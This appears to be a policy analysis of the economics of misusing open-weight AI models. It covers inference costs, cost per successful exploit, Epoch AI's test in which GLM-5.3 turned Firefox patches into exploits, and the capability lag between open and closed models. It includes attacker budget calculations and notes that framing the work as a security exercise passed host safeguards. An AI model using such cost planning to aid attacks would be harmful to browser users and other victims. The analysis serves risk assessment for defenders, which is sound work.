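A criminal group with $20,000 can't buy an eight-processor server, but it can rent one by the hour. The amount of text it can generate for that money then depends on how much the server produces per hour.

### From hourly cost to cost per token

Serving cost is what the operator pays to produce a given amount of output. The formula is:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost / tokens produced per hour × 1,000,000

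Suppose eight processors rent for $3 an hour each, or $24 an hour in total. If they produce 2,000 tokens per second for all users together, they produce 7.2 million tokens an hour, at $3.33 per million. At 200 tokens per second, the same processors cost $33 per million tokens. The rental price alone is therefore a poor guide to the cost of running a model.

People who own their hardware have to work out the hourly cost themselves. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, multiplies the price of a processor by 1.5 to cover the rest of the system, spreads the total over four years, and adds electricity and operations. For an H200 at the early-2025 price of $32,000, that gives:

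- hardware: $32,000 × 1.5 / (4 × 8,760 hours) = $1.37 an hour
- electricity: 0.7 kW × 1.3 for cooling and other overheads × $0.08 = $0.07 an hour
- operations: $0.25 an hour

The total is $1.69 an hour. Once the hardware is paid off, the cost drops to $0.32 an hour. Matsuoka estimates that companies with old, paid-off processors had about a threefold cost advantage in 2026 over a newcomer buying that year's hardware. They can sell tokens at a profit for less than a newcomer spends to produce them, so the price of new hardware is a poor guide to what users pay.

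### Batching and utilisation

A server can produce ten times as many tokens by batching, or handling many requests together. With forty requests in a batch, the processors can read a weight from memory once and use it for every request that needs it, so producing forty tokens takes much less than forty times as long as producing one. Mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.3 gain less from the first few extra requests because different tokens need different experts.

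If the $24-an-hour server writes 100 tokens per second for a single request, those tokens cost $67 per million. If it handles forty requests at once, at 50 tokens per second each, the cost falls to $3.33 per million, a twentieth as much, but each answer takes twice as long. Memory limits how many requests the server can handle at once. Eight H200s holding the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3 have room for about a million tokens of conversation, so forty requests could have at most about 26,000 tokens each.

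In September, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* measured how handling more requests at once lowers the cost of running GLM-5.3 on GB200 processors. A million tokens cost $0.087 with about six simultaneous requests and $0.035 with about 84. Fourteen times as many requests cut the cost by a factor of only 2.5, so most of the saving probably comes from the first few dozen requests.

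A group of attackers that works on forty targets at once can fill a batch without other customers, so its cost per token may come close to that of a commercial host. Someone who sends a private server one question at a time doesn't get the saving from batching.

Utilisation, the share of a server's capacity that is in use, matters as much as batching. The operator pays for idle hours too, so a server busy a quarter of the time costs four times as much per token as one that is always busy. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost on identical H100 processors ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens, depending on how heavily people used them. Large hosts can keep their machines busy by serving customers in many time zones.

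A lone user with a $3,000 gaming PC has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the PC draws 0.7 kW, electricity costs $0.20 per kWh, and Qwen3.8-27B writes 60 tokens per second. Electricity then costs $0.65 per million tokens. If the user bought the PC for this purpose and runs the model four hours a day for three years, the total cost, including the PC, is about $3.80 per million tokens. That is close to the $4.40 that hosts charge for a million output tokens from the much stronger GLM-5.3. Matsuoka similarly argues that organisations save money by running their own models only if they keep the hardware busy. Otherwise they have to be doing it for privacy or independence, and privacy may matter a lot to criminals.

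### What serving benchmarks measure

InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, runs open-weight models on real hardware and measures how many tokens each processor handles. It varies the number of simultaneous requests, then compares processors at the same speed per user, so that no processor looks cheap merely because it makes users wait. These are the figures for GLM-5.3 on 4 December 2026 from SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for GLM-5.3*, at 125 tokens per second per user:

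| Processor | Tokens per second per processor | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 52,305 | $0.012 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 24,804 | $0.021 |
| B200 | 14,724 | $0.033 |
| MI355X | 11,648 | $0.036 |
| B300 | 17,282 | $0.036 |

The basic formula reproduces these results. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs $2.31 an hour. At 52,305 tokens per second, it produces 188 million tokens an hour, which works out to $0.012 per million tokens.

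The cost of about one cent per million tokens is not directly comparable with the $4.40 price, because the benchmark counts input as well as output tokens. It imitates a coding agent, which sends its growing history back to the model at every step. If all the tokens were output, one GB300 would be generating output for 418 users at once, so nearly all of them must be input. Input costs much less to process, especially when the server still has the earlier part of the conversation in its cache.

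The figures are also close to a best case. They use the hourly costs of a very large cloud company that owns its processors, and a small customer renting the same chips would pay more. They apply to a 4-bit version of GLM-5.3, which may be less capable than the version Z.ai tested. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 linked processors, which would cost $166 an hour at $2.31 per processor. The one-cent figure holds only while there is enough work to keep those processors busy.

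Faster answers cost more. At 140 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis gives $0.04 for the GB300 and $0.22 for the MI355X, though some of the difference from the table may be due to when the measurements were taken. A serving cost should always come with the speed, the precision, the mix of input and output, and the date.

### Why the price is a different number

The price is what a user pays, and it can be far above or below the serving cost. FriendliAI's *glm 5.3 vs 5.3 flash* lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. If 95% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output, the average is:

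0.95 × $0.26 + 0.04 × $1.40 + 0.01 × $4.40 = $0.35 per million tokens

That is 10 to 29 times the costs in the table. The difference has to cover idle machines, staff and, in Z.ai's case, training, so not all of it is profit.

An average like this gives a more realistic estimate of an attack's cost than the output price alone. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an agent using GPT-5.2 that spent about $50 on 50 million tokens to exploit QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* reports spending $2,283 on 2.3 billion tokens. Both cost about $1 per million tokens.

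Margins depend on competition. Any company can host GLM-5.3, so a host that charges too much will lose customers. OpenAI decides who may sell GPT-5.6 Sol. It also keeps the model's size secret, so outsiders can see the price but can't calculate the cost of running it. Matsuoka puts the price of GLM-5.2 at about a sixth of the price of comparable closed models.

Subsidies lower the price, sometimes below cost. Z.ai's cheapest coding subscription cost $18 a month when GLM-5.3 came out. At the average price above, $18 buys about 52 million tokens, roughly what Heelan's agent used in three hours. At the MI355X's serving cost, $18 would cover 500 million tokens. If the plan's usage limits allowed it, a subscriber could use far more than $18 worth of tokens at list prices before Z.ai lost money on the computing.

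People who use a free tier or a stolen account don't pay what it costs to run the model. OpenAI pays for every answer it gives to people who use ChatGPT for free, and someone with a stolen API key or cloud account can run up a bill of thousands of dollars that the victim has to pay. How much these users can run a model depends on what the account allows and how soon somebody notices, not on the listed price.

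Analysts should therefore use the host's price for an actor who would go to a host, and the serving cost at realistic utilisation for one who would run the model privately. For questions about use that nobody can see, the private cost matters more, and it is usually higher.

### Cost per successful task

A cheap token is no bargain if the model needs many more attempts. Cost per successful task includes the failures:

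cost per successful task = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs $40 and 4% of attempts succeed, one success takes 25 attempts and costs $1,000 on average. An attacker with exactly $1,000 has only a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96^25). A 95% chance requires 74 attempts, or $2,960. For an actor with a fixed budget, the chance of success within that budget is more informative than the average cost.

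A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per success. Qubrid's *glm 53 flash benchmarks official and independent results* relays measurements by Artificial Analysis, in which GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task attempted and GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.09. If GLM-5.3 solved 10% of a set of hard tasks and Flash solved 1%, each success would cost $6.80 with GLM-5.3 and $9.00 with Flash. Flash is cheaper per success only if its success rate is more than about 13% of GLM-5.3's. It easily meets that condition on general tasks, since it scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index and GLM-5.3 scored 60, but it might not on the hardest exploits.

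The success rate depends on how many tokens the tester lets the model use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Heelan's successful run used 20 times that limit. A model that fails under AISI's limit may succeed for an attacker willing to spend $50.

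The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. If a model solves 4% of 100 tasks, it might have a 4% chance at each, or it might always solve four of them and never solve the other 96. In the second case, an attacker who needs to solve one of those 96 would fail no matter how much they spent. Analysts can tell these cases apart by running the model several times on each task and reporting the results for each one.

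It also assumes that checking an attempt costs almost nothing. That is roughly true of an exploit, which the attacker can run on a test machine to see whether it works, but not of a list of suspected flaws. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports a test of finding flaws that let one user open another's records. GLM-5.3 cost $0.15 per correct finding and Opus 4.8 cost $1.04. If only one report in four is correct, and a person paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check each, the checking costs $40 per correct finding, so the sevenfold difference between the models barely matters. Semgrep also warned that results on this task vary a lot between runs, and GLM-5.3 scored slightly below its predecessor.

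Some attempts can't be repeated. A failed attack on a bank's live network may alert its staff, who will block the next one. And a person with a biology question can get 25 answers but can't easily find out which is right.

The total cost should include labour and set-up, which are easy to leave out. In the Hacktron experiment, the experimenter spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends, which at $100 an hour adds $2,000 and nearly doubles the cost. Someone without that skill might not have succeeded at any price. The total should also include parallel attempts. Heelan ran four agents at once and put the true cost of the $50 success at nearer $150.

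A success rate based on a handful of successes is very uncertain, and so is any cost per success calculated from it. In early 2026 Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit flaws in Firefox, and two succeeded. That is about $2,000 per success, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $550 to $16,500.

### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

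The best evidence on what a serious attack costs with an open-weight model comes from the research group Epoch AI's paper *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so anyone can read a fix before the update that contains it comes out.

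Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Epoch told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and gave it no further help. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours and succeeded if the model built a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page.

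GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest success took about 12 hours, and the work on each version cost about $1,000 at hosts' prices. No host's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

Six out of six is the number of versions, so it doesn't give the success rate per attempt. The same $1,000 could cover one long attempt or 25 attempts at $40 each. The six results also weren't independent, because the versions came out within six weeks of one another and share most of their code. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect that fix to make similar attacks harder, so $1,000 may already be too low for current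 versions.

The $1,000 also excludes most of what Epoch spent on the Firefox work, which cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The criminal group would spend over $95,000 on its first exploit if it had to repeat all of that, but could produce about twenty for $20,000 if somebody gave it a finished set-up. One skilled team that shares its tools could therefore do more to make such attacks affordable than a large fall in token prices.

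The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing. With no successes, the average cost per success cannot be calculated, but for that model and set-up it was probably more than $33,000. If the average were $33,000 and attempts were independent, there would be only a 5% chance of spending $100,000 without a success. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November.

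Running the attack privately need not cost much more. The eight-processor server from the first example would cost $1,152 for 48 hours, close to what Epoch paid hosts. If it ran at a tenth of the hosts' speed, the same work would take 20 days and cost about $11,500, which the group could still afford.

These results largely answer the earlier question of whether a group with $20,000 could use GLM-5.3 against browsers that lack the latest update. Epoch's task was harder because its targets were fully updated, yet the computing for each success cost only a twentieth of the group's budget. The group could afford the tokens, but it would still need the set-up, a way to bring victims to the page, and a use for what it stole.

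### When models think for longer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and hosts charge for that reasoning as output. More reasoning usually gives better results, but each improvement costs more than the last. The scores and token counts below are Z.ai's results on its private coding test, as reported by SemiAnalysis. The costs are calculated from the output price of $4.40 and ignore input. They also treat the score as a success rate, which is only roughly right because partial work also earns credit.

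| Model and effort setting | Output tokens per task | Score | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, highest | 96,000 | 23.4% | $0.42 | $1.81 |
| GLM-5.3, middle | 50,000 | 31.4% | $0.22 | $0.70 |
| GLM-5.3, highest | 75,000 | 34.5% | $0.33 | $0.96 |

Moving GLM-5.3 from the middle setting to the highest adds $0.11 per attempt and 3.1 points to the score, so each extra success costs about $3.55, five times the average cost per success at the middle setting. The pattern is similar on ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks when given two hours per task and 130 when given six. If it used all the time available, it ran for about 17 hours per success with the two-hour limit, and raising the limit to six hours added about 139 hours of running time per additional success.

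The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that open weights become less dangerous if the most valuable abilities come to need very long reasoning, because whoever holds the weights must still pay for inference. For example, an attack that needed a hundred times as much inference as Epoch's would cost $100,000. The criminal group could not afford it, a company with $1 million a year could afford ten, and a state could easily afford it. Runs of that size would also tend to happen in large data centres, whose owners can cut off a customer.

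How much this reduces the risk depends on the harm. An exploit can be reused, so if one costs $100,000 and works on 100,000 people, the attacker pays a dollar per victim, and anyone who can raise the money may still find it worthwhile. If a fraud needs new reasoning for each victim, the attacker has to pay for it each time. That costs $0.44 per victim at 100,000 output tokens each, and $44 with a hundred times as much reasoning, which would make many small frauds unprofitable.

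The usual reply is that the cost of any given ability keeps falling. GLM-5.3-Flash came out within weeks of GLM-5.3 and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index, at about a seventh of the cost per task. In a September blog post, *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn concluded from Flash's release that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to anyone, and estimated that $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware was enough to run Flash.

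Better software lowers the cost even when the model and the processor stay the same. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* put the cost of GLM-5.2 on the MI355X at $0.040 per million tokens in August, with each user getting 50 tokens per second. By December GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture, cost $0.036 on the same processor at 125 tokens per second per user. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference can improve much faster than a chip's raw computing speed suggests.

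Costs won't necessarily fall smoothly. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that compression of the key-value cache, an important source of savings, is already near its theoretical limit. The analysis assumes that the data a processor must read per token falls by about 30% a year. At that rate alone, a hundredfold reduction would take more than a decade. Smaller models of equal ability have so far cut costs much faster than that.

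Ord's argument also depends on whether the extra reasoning happens during use or during training. Customers pay for it every time they use the model, unless the developer does it during training and teaches the model to reach the same answers more directly. In that case, the developer pays once and everyone who downloads the weights benefits. GLM-5.3 seems to be an example of this. Its price per token is the same as GLM-5.2's, but further training gave it a higher score with about half as many tokens, so the cost per success on Z.ai's test fell by more than half in two months.

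Expensive inference is therefore more likely to delay actors with little money than to exclude them. It protects most just after a new ability appears, when only the best models have it and they need long runs to use it. Even then, the protection can be slight. Epoch's attacks used one of the strongest open-weight models just weeks after its release, and each cost only about $1,000 despite taking 12 to 48 hours of continuous work.

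## Measuring how long a capability takes to spread

A closed developer's controls limit the use of a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model reaches the same level. Capability lag is the time between one class of model reaching a capability level and another class reaching it. For an open-weight model that scores S on a test:

capability lag = D − T

D is the date people could first download the model, and T is the date a closed model first scored at least S.

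yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to the general index from Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. The first closed model to score that much was GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 beat every open-weight model before them, and their lags ranged up to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

### Why the lag differs from today's gap

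In the same June figures, the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60, nine points more than GLM-5.2. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open-weight models would take to close that gap. GLM-5.3, which could be downloaded from 28 August, also scored 60. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so if Artificial Analysis had not changed its index in the meantime, the lag behind Fable 5 was less than three months.

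The same gap can mean different lags. An open-weight model that scores eight points below closed models is eight months behind if closed models gain one point a month, but four months behind if they gain two. Defenders need both figures, because the lag affects how long they have to prepare and the gap affects how much better their tools are than an attacker's.

Small errors in S can change the lag by months, because closed models improve in steps. Epoch AI gave the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Among closed models, GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. Kimi K2.6's lag behind these models is about five months at its central score, over eight months at the bottom of its range and zero at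 the top. Errors in different models' scores tend to go in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than this, but reporting it to a tenth of a month is still too precise.

### Published estimates and why they disagree

Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag was four months for January to May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber tests. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one gaming card. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models.

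| Estimate | Date | Models and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit one gaming card; four general measures | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models; Epoch's general index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2; Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro; cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3; Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |
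| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. AISI found two different lags for GLM-5.2 in cyber work alone. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer such simulations. Still, a real attack is more like the network simulation than the short tasks, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

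The number of tokens a tester allows can affect a model's results more than the lag between closed and open-weight models does. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of the cyber tasks models can handle, in human working time. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long. But when the researchers let the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is ten months of progress at the study's rate. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could more than make up for the lag by using five times as many.

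Public tests also tend to make the lag look short, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private. This probably explains part of the difference between Raschka's estimate of three months and the longer estimates.

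The lag also depends on the counting method. Suppose the best closed model, released in January, scores 50, a new closed model released in April scores 60, and an open-weight model released in June scores 50. The formula above gives a lag of five months. Epoch AI instead counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. That day is at the end of March, so the lag on the open-weight model's release date is two months. Epoch AI then adds a day to the lag for each day without a stronger open-weight model, and averages the daily figures.

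Epoch also counts near-ties as catching up. It re-estimated all the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. The six-month figure fits better with the average gap of eight points. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the best score by a closed model on Epoch's index rose by about 1.2 points a month, and at that pace eight points takes nearly seven months.

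Comparisons between countries measure something different, although people often treat the two as the same. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That comparison includes Chinese models whose weights are not available to download.

An index can also change between two measurements. Fable 5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, but Willison later reported 53 for its successor, Fable 5.1, probably because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. On the later scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and only Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Comparing Kimi's 55 with Fable 5's earlier 60 would make the open-weight model look much further behind than it was.

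### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. They used different benchmarks for each era because older ones become too easy to be useful for distinguishing between good models. For the era of reasoning models, they found that DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. For the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

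Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on the starting model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, and GLM-5.2 passed it after six months. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the time fell by less than a third.

Other evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its later figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that the lag shrank. On general ability, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 3.5 months in October 2025, compared with four in May 2026, but the earlier estimate's 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months is too wide to show whether the lag changed. Epoch also found that the gap had sometimes closed. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

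All of these figures count from a closed model's public release, but the developer has the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. A developer that warns defenders during this time can give them months to prepare, which the formula leaves out.

### Repeating the gaming-card measurement in 2026

The estimate for a single gaming card is the most relevant to use that nobody can observe, and also the oldest in the table. Epoch AI first calculated the largest model that a top gaming card could hold at 4 bits per weight, which was about 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the best scores of models within those limits and another through the best scores of all models, and measured the average time between the lines.

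The range of 6 to 12 months mostly reflects differences between the four measures. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to train them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

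Epoch's later scores allow a rough repeat of this measurement. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion weights, so it is within the limit for an RTX 5090. It came out on 25 February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch's general index. The best closed models seem to have first passed that score in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3, so the lag was about ten months. Qwen 3.6 Flash scored only 145.2 in late April 2026, so if it is the same size, the lag had grown to a year.

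These figures are near the top of the old range and well above the 6.3 months that Epoch found in 2025 on the other general index. The lag for home users may have grown, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models and a different index. Epoch tested the version of Qwen 3.5 Flash that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy run at home might score lower.

Newer model designs help the home user by needing less memory for a conversation. Epoch assumed a conversation of only 8,000 tokens, which would take 6.6 GiB, and noted that 20,000 tokens would take about 15 GiB. In a newer design such as Qwen 3.6 27B's, 20,000 tokens take about 1.3 GB. The card can therefore hold a larger model, or enough text for work that would not have fitted in 2025.

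The measurement needs another update to include the newer Qwen4-35B-A3B, which scores 25 on the Artificial Analysis index. To find the model's lag, an analyst would need the date when a closed model first matched that score on the same version of the index.

### What cheaper computing gives attackers and defenders

Leading developers can stay ahead even while their older capabilities spread to everybody else. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model of training costs:

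p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing for training, and p is the finished model's performance. The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance each year. For example, training a program to recognise objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

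Pilz and colleagues define the access effect as the fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance, which lets more people reach an ability that only the richest developers once had. They define the performance effect as the rise in the performance a fixed budget can buy, which lets the richest developers move on to something better in the meantime. By the time a small company can afford to train a model that finds software flaws, the leading developers will probably have one that finds more.

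The access effect limits how long defenders have to prepare, and the time available depends on the attacker. If a closed model becomes able to attack browsers today, a criminal group that rents processors may have to wait only until a large open-weight model can do the same, perhaps four to seven months on AISI's estimate. A lone user with a gaming card may have to wait ten months or more. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities spread without the same safeguards.

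Defenders can reasonably expect to use the time well because of the performance effect. If they have access to a leading developer's model, they can use it to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

In some fields, a better model may not be enough to defend against misuse of a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. In that case, the lag before the capability spreads only postpones the harm, and they recommend that governments act early to restrict the spread.

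The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest developer's digit reader is now hardly better than a student's. Greater spending widens the advantage. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, a sum few other developers could match.

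The basic model assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, its abilities spread to anyone with enough hardware in a day, rather than gradually as the price of training fell. The remaining obstacle was the cost of inference.

### How quickly inference gets cheaper

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token on offer, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with the same score.

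Earlier estimates that prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year used the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline, partly because newer models generate more tokens to answer the same question. Their figure is therefore closer to what a user pays to complete a task.

The rate of price decline varies greatly with the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price of the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. The general range covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than all earlier models. Including all models almost halved the rate.

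A third figure is more useful for someone who already owns a computer. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and removed the effect of falling hardware costs. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Cheaper chips don't help people who have already bought theirs, so their costs may fall at roughly this slower rate.

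None of these rates was measured on cyberattacks. The closest benchmark in the study, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. It had only 21 price observations, too few to show that the price had fallen at all.

AISI has a little direct evidence on cyber work. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair with similar overall results, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The open-weight models came out only four or five months after the closed ones but were about 2.5 and 45 times cheaper. These figures reflect the developers' list prices, so part of the difference is profit margin. Still, they suggest that the price can drop sharply when an open-weight model catches up, instead of falling at a steady yearly rate.

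### Time to affordability

If a task costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost C / r^t after t years. The task becomes affordable when that equals the actor's budget, B. Solving for t gives:

time to affordability = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

For a task that costs $10,000 and an actor who can spend $500, C / B is 20. The wait depends strongly on which of the rates applies:

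| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Time until $10,000 falls to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Lowest band of scores | 5.6 years |
| 3 times | Better algorithms alone | 2.7 years |
| 5 times | Bottom of the main range | 1.9 years |
| 10 times | Top of the main range | 1.3 years |
| 31 times | Highest band of scores | 0.9 years |

If the price of inference falls fivefold each year, an actor with $1,000 would be able to afford a capability only five months sooner than one with $500. A limit that depends on this price therefore delays poorer actors by months or a few years, even those with far less money.

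The formula works only for costs that fall with the price of inference. Suppose $400 of the $10,000 pays for a test machine and other items that don't get cheaper. That leaves only $100 of the actor's $500 for inference, so the remaining $9,600 must fall 96-fold. If prices fall fivefold each year, this takes 2.8 years instead of 1.9. If the fixed costs were more than $500, the task would never become affordable. This matters for attacks such as Epoch's on Firefox, where the set-up cost far more than the computing for each success.

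The formula also needs a starting cost, C, which exists only once somebody has done the task. Epoch's attempts on Chrome all failed, so there is no C for that attack. An analyst could reasonably estimate when a lone user with $100 could afford the Firefox attack, which takes $1,000 of inference (1.4 years if the cost falls fivefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold), but not when anyone will be able to attack Chrome this way.

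### When the trends mislead

**Benchmark tuning** can make an ability seem to spread faster than it does. If a developer trains a cheap model on problems that resemble a public test, the price of a given score falls, but real work may cost as much as before. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests they had chosen, but still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

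Hardware shortages could slow or reverse the fall in prices. Bogaart and colleagues reported estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. Prices can't keep falling quickly for long if demand keeps outgrowing capacity. A shortage would mostly affect people who rent processors or pay a host to run a model, not those who already own a machine.

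**Developers may withhold weights.** The lag depends on the decisions of a few companies, and it grows by a month for every month that none of them publishes a stronger model. In spring 2026, Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a service, although it scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which added two weeks to that model's lag. The lag also looks shorter than it is because closed developers, as Epoch AI points out, don't always release their most capable systems, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results.

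**Further training** can produce a sudden jump without any change in hardware. In the roughly two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the ExploitBench score more than doubled and the cost per success on Z.ai's coding test fell by about 60%. It would be a mistake to extrapolate that pace to a full year, because the cost would then fall more than a hundredfold, which is far outside the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

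Closed models also make such jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, roughly seven months ahead of the trend. By August, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. An analyst who added the usual six-month lag to the seven-month lead would have expected open-weight models to catch up after about 13 months, in May 2027. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, and GLM-5.3 looks weaker on Epoch's broader cyber index. But anyone who had planned on 13 months to repair the kind of flaw used in ExploitBench would have had less than five.

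## Counting copies, hosts and users

A short capability lag means that many people could soon have an ability, but not that they already do. To find out how far a model has spread, analysts count downloads, modified versions, servers and users. No central source has complete data, because people can run open-weight models on any suitable machine, according to a brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute.

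### How Hugging Face counts downloads

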